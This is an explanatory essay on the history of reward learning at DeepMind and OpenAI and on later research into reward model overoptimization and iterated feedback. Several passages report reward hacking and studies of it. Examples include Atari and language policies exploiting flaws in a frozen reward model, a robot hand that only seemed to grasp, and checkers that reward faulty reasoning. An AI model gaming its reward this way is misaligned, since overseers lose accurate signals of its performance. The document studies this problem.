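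The second question was harder to study without language. Besides the agent that writes fantasy novels, the agenda describes one that runs experiments and writes a research paper. A helper would check whether the experiments were done correctly, whether the paper reports them accurately, and whether it is clear and new. All of this involves reading and writing. Leike's team could put off language while it worked on the first step, but its own examples suggest it would have needed language eventually.

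### A score to check against

Games also made the results easy to check. The 2018 agenda says that games are useful for research because progress is easy to measure. It recommends that researchers use the Atari study's method in other games and simulations, hiding the score from the agent and using that score to simulate human feedback and check the reward model.

For example, Leike and colleagues reproduce graphs from that study, which compare the learned reward with the true score over stretches of 1,000 steps. With a perfect reward model, all the points would lie on a straight line. They came fairly close in Beamrider, Hero and Q\*bert, but not in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. The researchers could see where the reward model had failed without asking for anyone's opinion. OpenAI's summarization team had no such score, so its researchers had to compare the labelers' judgments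 with their own to discover that the labelers preferred copied sentences.

A reliable check was valuable because nobody knew whether the method would work. Leike told 80,000 Hours that when the 2017 project began, he thought they probably wouldn't get good results in the time they had. He also believed researchers make progress on whatever they can measure, and gave the Atari games and ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, as examples. He wanted similar benchmarks for safety.

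But text tasks can also have a hidden answer. Ziegler and colleagues' oracle was a program that scored how positive a text was. Irving's slides propose testing debate on a subject where the researchers know the truth. The researchers would reward successful lies more than successful honesty and see how large the advantage had to be before honesty lost. DeepMind's team also gave up some of Atari's convenience when it moved to 3D worlds, where it had to build the environments and couldn't rely on established scores. The known score was an advantage of games, but neither the agenda nor Leike's interviews give it as a reason to avoid language.

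### Who had the language models

OpenAI had better language models than DeepMind, and had them earlier. It released the first GPT in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. DeepMind announced Gopher, its first model on the scale of GPT-3, in December 2021, when Leike had already been at OpenAI for most of a year. DeepMind's researchers could have used Gopher before the announcement, but they probably had no model of that scale during most of Leike's time there.

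Irving's team, by contrast, worked in the same lab as the people who built GPT-2. One of those builders, Alec Radford, had already helped Christiano with the 2017 prototype.

The prototype also shows that Christiano and Irving were already committed to language a year before the first GPT, so the models can't be the reason they were interested. But the prototype's poor results suggest that their interest didn't get them far without a capable model.

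In August 2019, OpenAI publicly released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the same size that Ziegler and colleagues used for their published results. DeepMind's researchers could then have repeated those experiments on a public model, so lack of access can't fully explain why they published no language experiments in 2020. More plausibly, none of the laboratory's main projects depended on a large language model, so a safety team that wanted to be close to those projects had little reason to start with one.

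### Did money decide it?

The dates don't support the idea that OpenAI began working on language for commercial reasons, although it later sold access to its language models. OpenAI set up a profit-making company in March 2019 and opened its API, the interface through which developers pay to use its models, in June 2020, about three years after Christiano's prototype.

The researchers don't mention products when explaining their motives either. Christiano recalls that he wanted a basic version of learning from human feedback in place so that he could work on amplification, and that he thought researchers would learn more from building such systems than from arguing about them. Irving foresaw that this kind of research could make AI more capable, because it lets developers get powerful behavior out of weak human feedback. But when Filan raised this, Irving treated it as a risk he had chosen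 to accept.

Commercial interest better explains what happened later. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that learning from human feedback had made models much more valuable commercially, which made it more attractive for companies to fund similar research. This could help explain why OpenAI expanded the work after 2020, and perhaps why other laboratories took it up. Critics have argued that the research sped up a commercial race through ChatGPT, and Christiano has disputed how much it contributed. That dispute is about the effects of the work and provides little evidence about why it started.

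### What happened when Irving and Leike changed laboratories

Both team leaders later changed laboratories, Irving moving to DeepMind and Leike to OpenAI. This is a partial test of whether people or institutions determined the domain. If people did, Irving should have continued with language and Leike with simulated worlds. If institutions did, the two should have switched domains.

Irving left OpenAI between its two papers on summarization, which came out in September 2019 and September 2020. He told Filan that he continued the same research at DeepMind, and that his first work there was "sort of pure language". Besides GopherCite, that work included a system in which one language model writes questions designed to get bad answers from another. His team could generate a million questions this way and use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to find the ones that had worked.

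Leike joined OpenAI at the start of 2021 and switched to language. *AI alignment at OpenAI* (Harris, 2021) describes him that September as working with GPT-3 and still exploring recursive reward modeling. OpenAI published the book summaries, the first large test of that method, that month. The switch fits his 2019 advice that safety researchers should work on the technology their laboratory was using to pursue AGI, which at OpenAI now meant language models.

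So Irving's move suggests that researchers bring their choice of domain with them, while Leike's suggests that they adopt the laboratory's. But both moves are hard to interpret because GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and after that, researchers at either laboratory had good reason to turn to language. Leike might have switched to language even if he had stayed at DeepMind, and he may have chosen OpenAI partly because he was already interested in its models.

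The delay after Irving's arrival is more informative. At least a year and a half passed between his move and GopherCite, DeepMind's first published application of reward modeling to its own large language model. In between, he and his colleagues published a paper arguing that language systems deserved attention, but it contained no experiments. ML Anthology also lists him as an author of *Improving Language Models by Retrieving from Trillions of Tokens* (2022), a DeepMind paper about improving language models in general. Irving described his work at DeepMind as scaling up models and then tuning them for safety algorithms. It seems that Irving was already convinced that language mattered but still had to wait for suitable models, which he helped to build.

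His arrival didn't move all of DeepMind's safety research to language either. By May 2022, the Scalable Alignment Team, which he led, worked mainly with large language models and relied on close cooperation with the groups that trained them. A separate Alignment Team ran many smaller projects, largely chosen by its members. The study of safe exploration in 3D worlds had come out only that January and still listed Leike as an author.

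The two teams' different goals are the explanation with the strongest evidence. Leike and Irving both described the split between agents and question answering in 2019, and Irving's team kept working on language even when it had to use people instead of models. The next best explanation is Leike's view that safety researchers should work with their laboratory's main technology. He stated this view at the time, and it fits what he did after his move. The gap in language models is just as well documented, but nobody on DeepMind's team gave it as a reason, so its influence there has to be inferred from the dates. Games were convenient because their scores were known, but this gave nobody a reason to avoid text. There is much less evidence that beliefs about grounding kept DeepMind's team away from language, and commercial motives came too late to explain why OpenAI's team started working on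 it.

These explanations also depend on each other. A laboratory that expects AGI to come from agents in simulated worlds has less reason to build a large language model, so a safety team there that wants to work on the main technology will study agents. If DeepMind had built a model like GPT-2 in 2018, Leike's principle would have given him a reason to work on it, and his interest in agents might have mattered less.

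## Which findings from the games held for language models?

Most of the Atari experiments' findings about reward models also held for language models, and later researchers could measure them more precisely. But choosing comparisons by the reward model's uncertainty, which hadn't helped in Atari, began to help with language models. Exploration also became much easier, because the policy no longer started from random behavior.

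### Demonstrations before preferences

The Atari policy imitated a person before it learned from preferences, and the standard method for training language models follows the same order. Researchers first train a pretrained model to imitate replies written by people, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then train it using a reward model. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) started every policy from a GPT-3 model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations written for InstructGPT.

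The language recipe didn't necessarily come from Atari. Gao and colleagues cite the Atari paper for learning from human feedback in general, not for the order of training. Irving worked on both the Atari system and OpenAI's first language project, but the main models in that project started directly from GPT-2. AlphaGo had also copied expert games before it improved through self-play, so starting with imitation was a familiar idea before 2018.

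The two recipes also use demonstrations differently. The Atari system kept them in memory and imitated them throughout training, and phasing out the imitation hurt the agent in the hardest games. A language model usually trains on demonstrations only at the start. A KL penalty can then keep it close to the model that imitation produced.

### How far can a policy go on a frozen reward model?

Text has no game score to check a reward model against, and tracing how quality changes during training would take a great many human judgments. Gao and colleagues therefore used a simulated judge, much like the synthetic oracle in the Atari experiments. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project, stood in for the human and labeled 100,000 pairs of replies. They called its output the "gold" reward. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion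 parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They froze each proxy, optimized against it and tracked the gold reward.

They optimized in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ replies and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This leaves the model unchanged but still moves the output away from what the model would normally write, by a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 replies and 10 nats for 60,000.

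Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting model's gold reward to zero. The gold reward then followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The number $\alpha$ describes the improvement from optimizing the proxy, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gold reward. Both have different values for the two methods. With best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1 when $d = 2$ (4 nats), and by $d = 4$ (16 nats) the replies are no better than at the start. With reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy reward can keep rising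 while the gold reward falls.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using runs with up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could move further from their starting point before the gold reward fell. More labels helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy didn't exploit the reward model any more than a smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter policy had less to gain because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance as the 1.2-billion-parameter policy's.

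At any given distance from the starting model, policies trained with the KL penalty had no higher gold reward than policies trained without it. The penalty worked like stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

They attribute most of the eventual decline to replies unlike those the proxy reward model was trained on. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps writing longer answers after they stop being better. The Hero agent that aimed at spiders and turned away had exploited the same kind of error in its reward model. The main difference is that a new Atari policy had to learn the game from a frozen reward model, while a fine-tuned language model starts with replies the reward model can score fairly accurately, so it tends to improve before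 it gets worse.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimization.

These findings concern the gap between the reward model and its judge. Gao and colleagues point out that an experiment with a simulated judge can't measure the gap between a judge's choices and what people want. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object was an example of that second gap.

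### What more labels can buy

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ nats on the policy's distance from the starting model, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

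The argument treats alignment as picking the best item from a random collection. Suppose the quality of replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ random replies is then about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the average when $m$ is large. In this simplified model, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different replies and give no information about any others, so the policy's replies can't be better on average than the best of those $2M$. The distance limit separately caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, and the lower of the two caps applies.

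How far a policy can usefully move from its starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. If the formula held exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the improvement by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99% of the variation in the best gold reward, compared with 80% for one based on $\sqrt{M}$. A curve based on $\ln M$ fit almost as well, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted replies from a stored set of 8,192 per prompt rather than training policies, and the law still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning and human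 judges.

### Do fresh labels still help?

Online feedback had repaired the faults that Atari policies exploited. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what it could do for language models. Suppose a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, each stage adds $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\ln(d/k))$, which gives a total of

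$$d(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k)$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further stage adds less than the one before.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small language models and a simulated judge. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once policies had moved more than about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at large distances. The gains mostly leveled off after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained in every setup the researchers tried.

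The best approach was to keep all the labels from earlier rounds and restart the policy from the supervised model each round. A policy that continued from the previous round could fail to recover from earlier over-optimization, even with an updated reward model. The Atari agents had usually recovered without a restart. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a policy trained for a long time varies its output too little to learn new behavior.

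In the Atari experiments, online feedback meant both new behavior and new judgments of it. Language model researchers often use "online" for training in which the policy keeps writing new replies but a frozen reward model scores them. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared this with training on replies the model had written beforehand. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested its instruction following on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model judges the replies. The starting model scored 27%. Training on the fixed replies raised this to 53%, and training on fresh ones raised it to 83%. Refreshing the replies every ten steps worked almost as well, at 82%.

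Such results are common. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) lists eight earlier studies in which training on the model's current output beat training on a fixed set of human feedback. But *CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference training across languages, found that training on a fixed dataset brought an early and lasting gain, while online training stayed close to the baseline. The paper attributes this to the policy continuing to exploit the reward model's biases as its own output changed, which is another case of the frozen reward model problem. Training on fresh replies can be more effective, but the reward model still has to be corrected.

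The strongest recent evidence for collecting labels during training comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The researchers updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their method matched ordinary training on 200,000 collected in advance.

Much of the gain came from choosing which pairs of replies to ask about. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 replies. The reward model had 100 small additional networks, each making its own prediction, and the system asked about the pair on which these predictions varied most. When the task was to name the sentiment of a comment, for example, a choice between "positive" and "neutral" was informative, while one between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" was not.

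It isn't clear why choosing by disagreement helped here but not in Atari, since the tasks, the networks and the measure of uncertainty were all different. The newer approach did remove one practical obstacle, the need for several full reward models. Its additional networks shared most of the reward model's computation and increased its size by less than 5%.

Even with frequent updates, earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to the training signal for every reply. Their judge was also simulated, using a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They project that their method with a million labels would match ordinary training with a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

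Outside such experiments, the developers of both Claude and Llama have also used repeated rounds of feedback, according to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025).

### Why exploration became easier

An Atari agent that started by pressing buttons at random could give the judge nothing to prefer, but a pretrained language model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing. When asked for a summary, it usually writes something like one, and if it writes several, some will be better than others, so a judge can give useful feedback from the first comparison. Pretraining gives the model much of the starting ability that Atari agents got from recorded games.

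This is why most online training for language models has no special method of exploration. *General Exploratory Bonus* notes that it relies on the randomness with which the model picks each word. That works as long as good replies aren't too rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains the idea needed to solve a problem. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 1.6% with 16 attempts and over 99.9% with 8,192, but few training runs can make that many attempts per prompt.

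The Atari problem also occurs with language models when tasks are hard enough. On math problems, Lanchantin and colleagues gave the model a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. One of the algorithms they tested, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so training makes the right ones more likely with a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones less likely with a weight of 0.25. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

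The same happens if all eight answers are right. Direct preference optimization needs one right and one wrong answer to form a pair, so in their experiments with it the researchers had to skip about half of the mathematics problems in each batch.

### Did the early move to language pay off?

Preference learning itself worked for language models too. The work began with an unpromising prototype in 2017 and led to InstructGPT within five years. Dario Amodei has since said that it was also why language models were scaled up, because those of the time weren't smart enough to benefit from human feedback.

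But Christiano and Irving had wanted preference learning mainly as a step toward debate and iterated amplification, and those methods took much longer. In the comments on the 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano called this the big miscalculation. He had expected debate and decomposition, in which models split a task into smaller ones, to give interesting results with a model the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he was off by a factor of about 100.

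This gave him what he considered the most compelling argument against the value of the early work. If the follow-up methods weren't going to work on GPT-3 anyway, safety researchers could have left preference learning to others and spent those years on approaches that suited smaller models. OpenAI's book summaries are only a partial counterexample, because GPT-3 didn't have to work out how to split up the book.

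Christiano still thought the work had been worthwhile. Debate and recursive reward modeling need many of the same techniques, especially a way to learn from expensive human judgments. He thought others would eventually have developed the method, but having it earlier let safety researchers start sooner on the work that followed.

In the same thread, a commenter who credited ChatGPT's success to human feedback guessed that the chatbot had brought advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought it forward by one to four weeks, and thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had about the same effect.

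The commenter's best evidence against this was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved much worse than ChatGPT and had apparently not been trained on human preferences. Another participant replied that earlier models without such training had avoided some of Sydney's faults, so Microsoft may have trained it badly. The exchange leaves unclear how much preference learning mattered commercially, and both sides' estimates in weeks are guesses.

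### Rewards that a program can check

Leike said in the Future of Life Institute interview that he had expected people to build agents that use a mouse and keyboard, but that nobody had a reward function for them. Developers have since supplied part of that reward function by training on tasks whose results a program can check. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this as the usual approach for mathematics, code and other questions with definite answers, and say that reward models are used for open-ended requests.

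A checker doesn't predict what a person would prefer, so it avoids the errors of a learned reward model. But it is a handwritten reward function, like the score in the boat race. It rewards only what it measures, so a model that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning gets the full reward.

Lanchantin and colleagues' data preparation shows that a reliable check can be limited to a narrow range of problems. Their program compared the model's final answer with a known one, treating 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. They removed problems that asked for a proof, because comparing answers can't verify one. They also removed multiple-choice questions, where a model could be rewarded for guessing, and artificially generated problems whose reference answers might be wrong, where a correct solution could go unrewarded.

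Checked rewards and reward models can work together. The researchers trained one model with a checker for mathematics and a reward model for ordinary requests, and its average results were better than with either reward alone. It also did better on ordinary requests than a model trained only on those. This matters because earlier work had found that training on human preferences alone could make a model worse at tasks with definite answers.

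### An agent with a keyboard and mouse

Google DeepMind now combines language models with the kind of agent Leike had in mind. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, December 2025) presents an agent that follows instructions in ordinary language to play commercial video games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim. It sees only the screen and acts with 96 keys and a mouse. It also plays in the Playhouse, the simulated house from DeepMind's 2022 study of human feedback.

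SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini, DeepMind's general-purpose model, and its training again began with demonstrations. People recorded themselves playing, often in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. Gemini added written reasoning and dialogue to a smaller set of examples to teach the agent to connect what it says with what it does. The agent then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a saved moment in a game, an instruction and a program that checked whether the agent had succeeded. The team kept only tasks that a person could finish within a time limit, which also removed many that the agent was unlikely to solve.

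To test the finished agent, the team scored it in three ways:

- **Game state:** in research environments, a program reads the positions of objects directly, for example to check whether the agent has lifted a cube.
- **Screen and controls:** commercial games rarely reveal their internal state, so a program looks for text on the screen, such as a message that the player has collected something. It can also check colors and the agent's key presses.
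- **Human raters:** where nobody can easily write such a program, five people watch a video of the attempt and judge whether it succeeded.

The second method needed safeguards against accidental success. Some tasks required the message to stay on the screen for several seconds, which favors an agent that stops when it has finished. Others limited how many actions the agent could take after completing the instruction.

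SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its 2024 predecessor and came close to human players, both on the automatic tests and according to human raters. It still lagged in combat and gathering resources. The human scores slightly understate what people can do, since some tasks allowed only three seconds and players often ran out of time.

Leike was therefore right about the agents and their controls, at least in games, which are quite different from the emails and web searches he used as examples. Unlike his team's agents in 2019, SIMA 2 began with a model that already understood language and images. A program could judge many of its tasks, but the rest still required human judgment. The SIMA 2 team collected verdicts on single attempts and comparisons of pairs, much as in 2017, and used them to evaluate agents and calibrate reward models.

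In another experiment, Gemini generated tasks for SIMA 2 in an unfamiliar environment and scored its attempts, and SIMA 2 learned new skills there without human demonstrations. With this method, researchers don't have to write a checker for every task, but the agent's progress depends on a trained model's scores, which the agent may learn to exploit.
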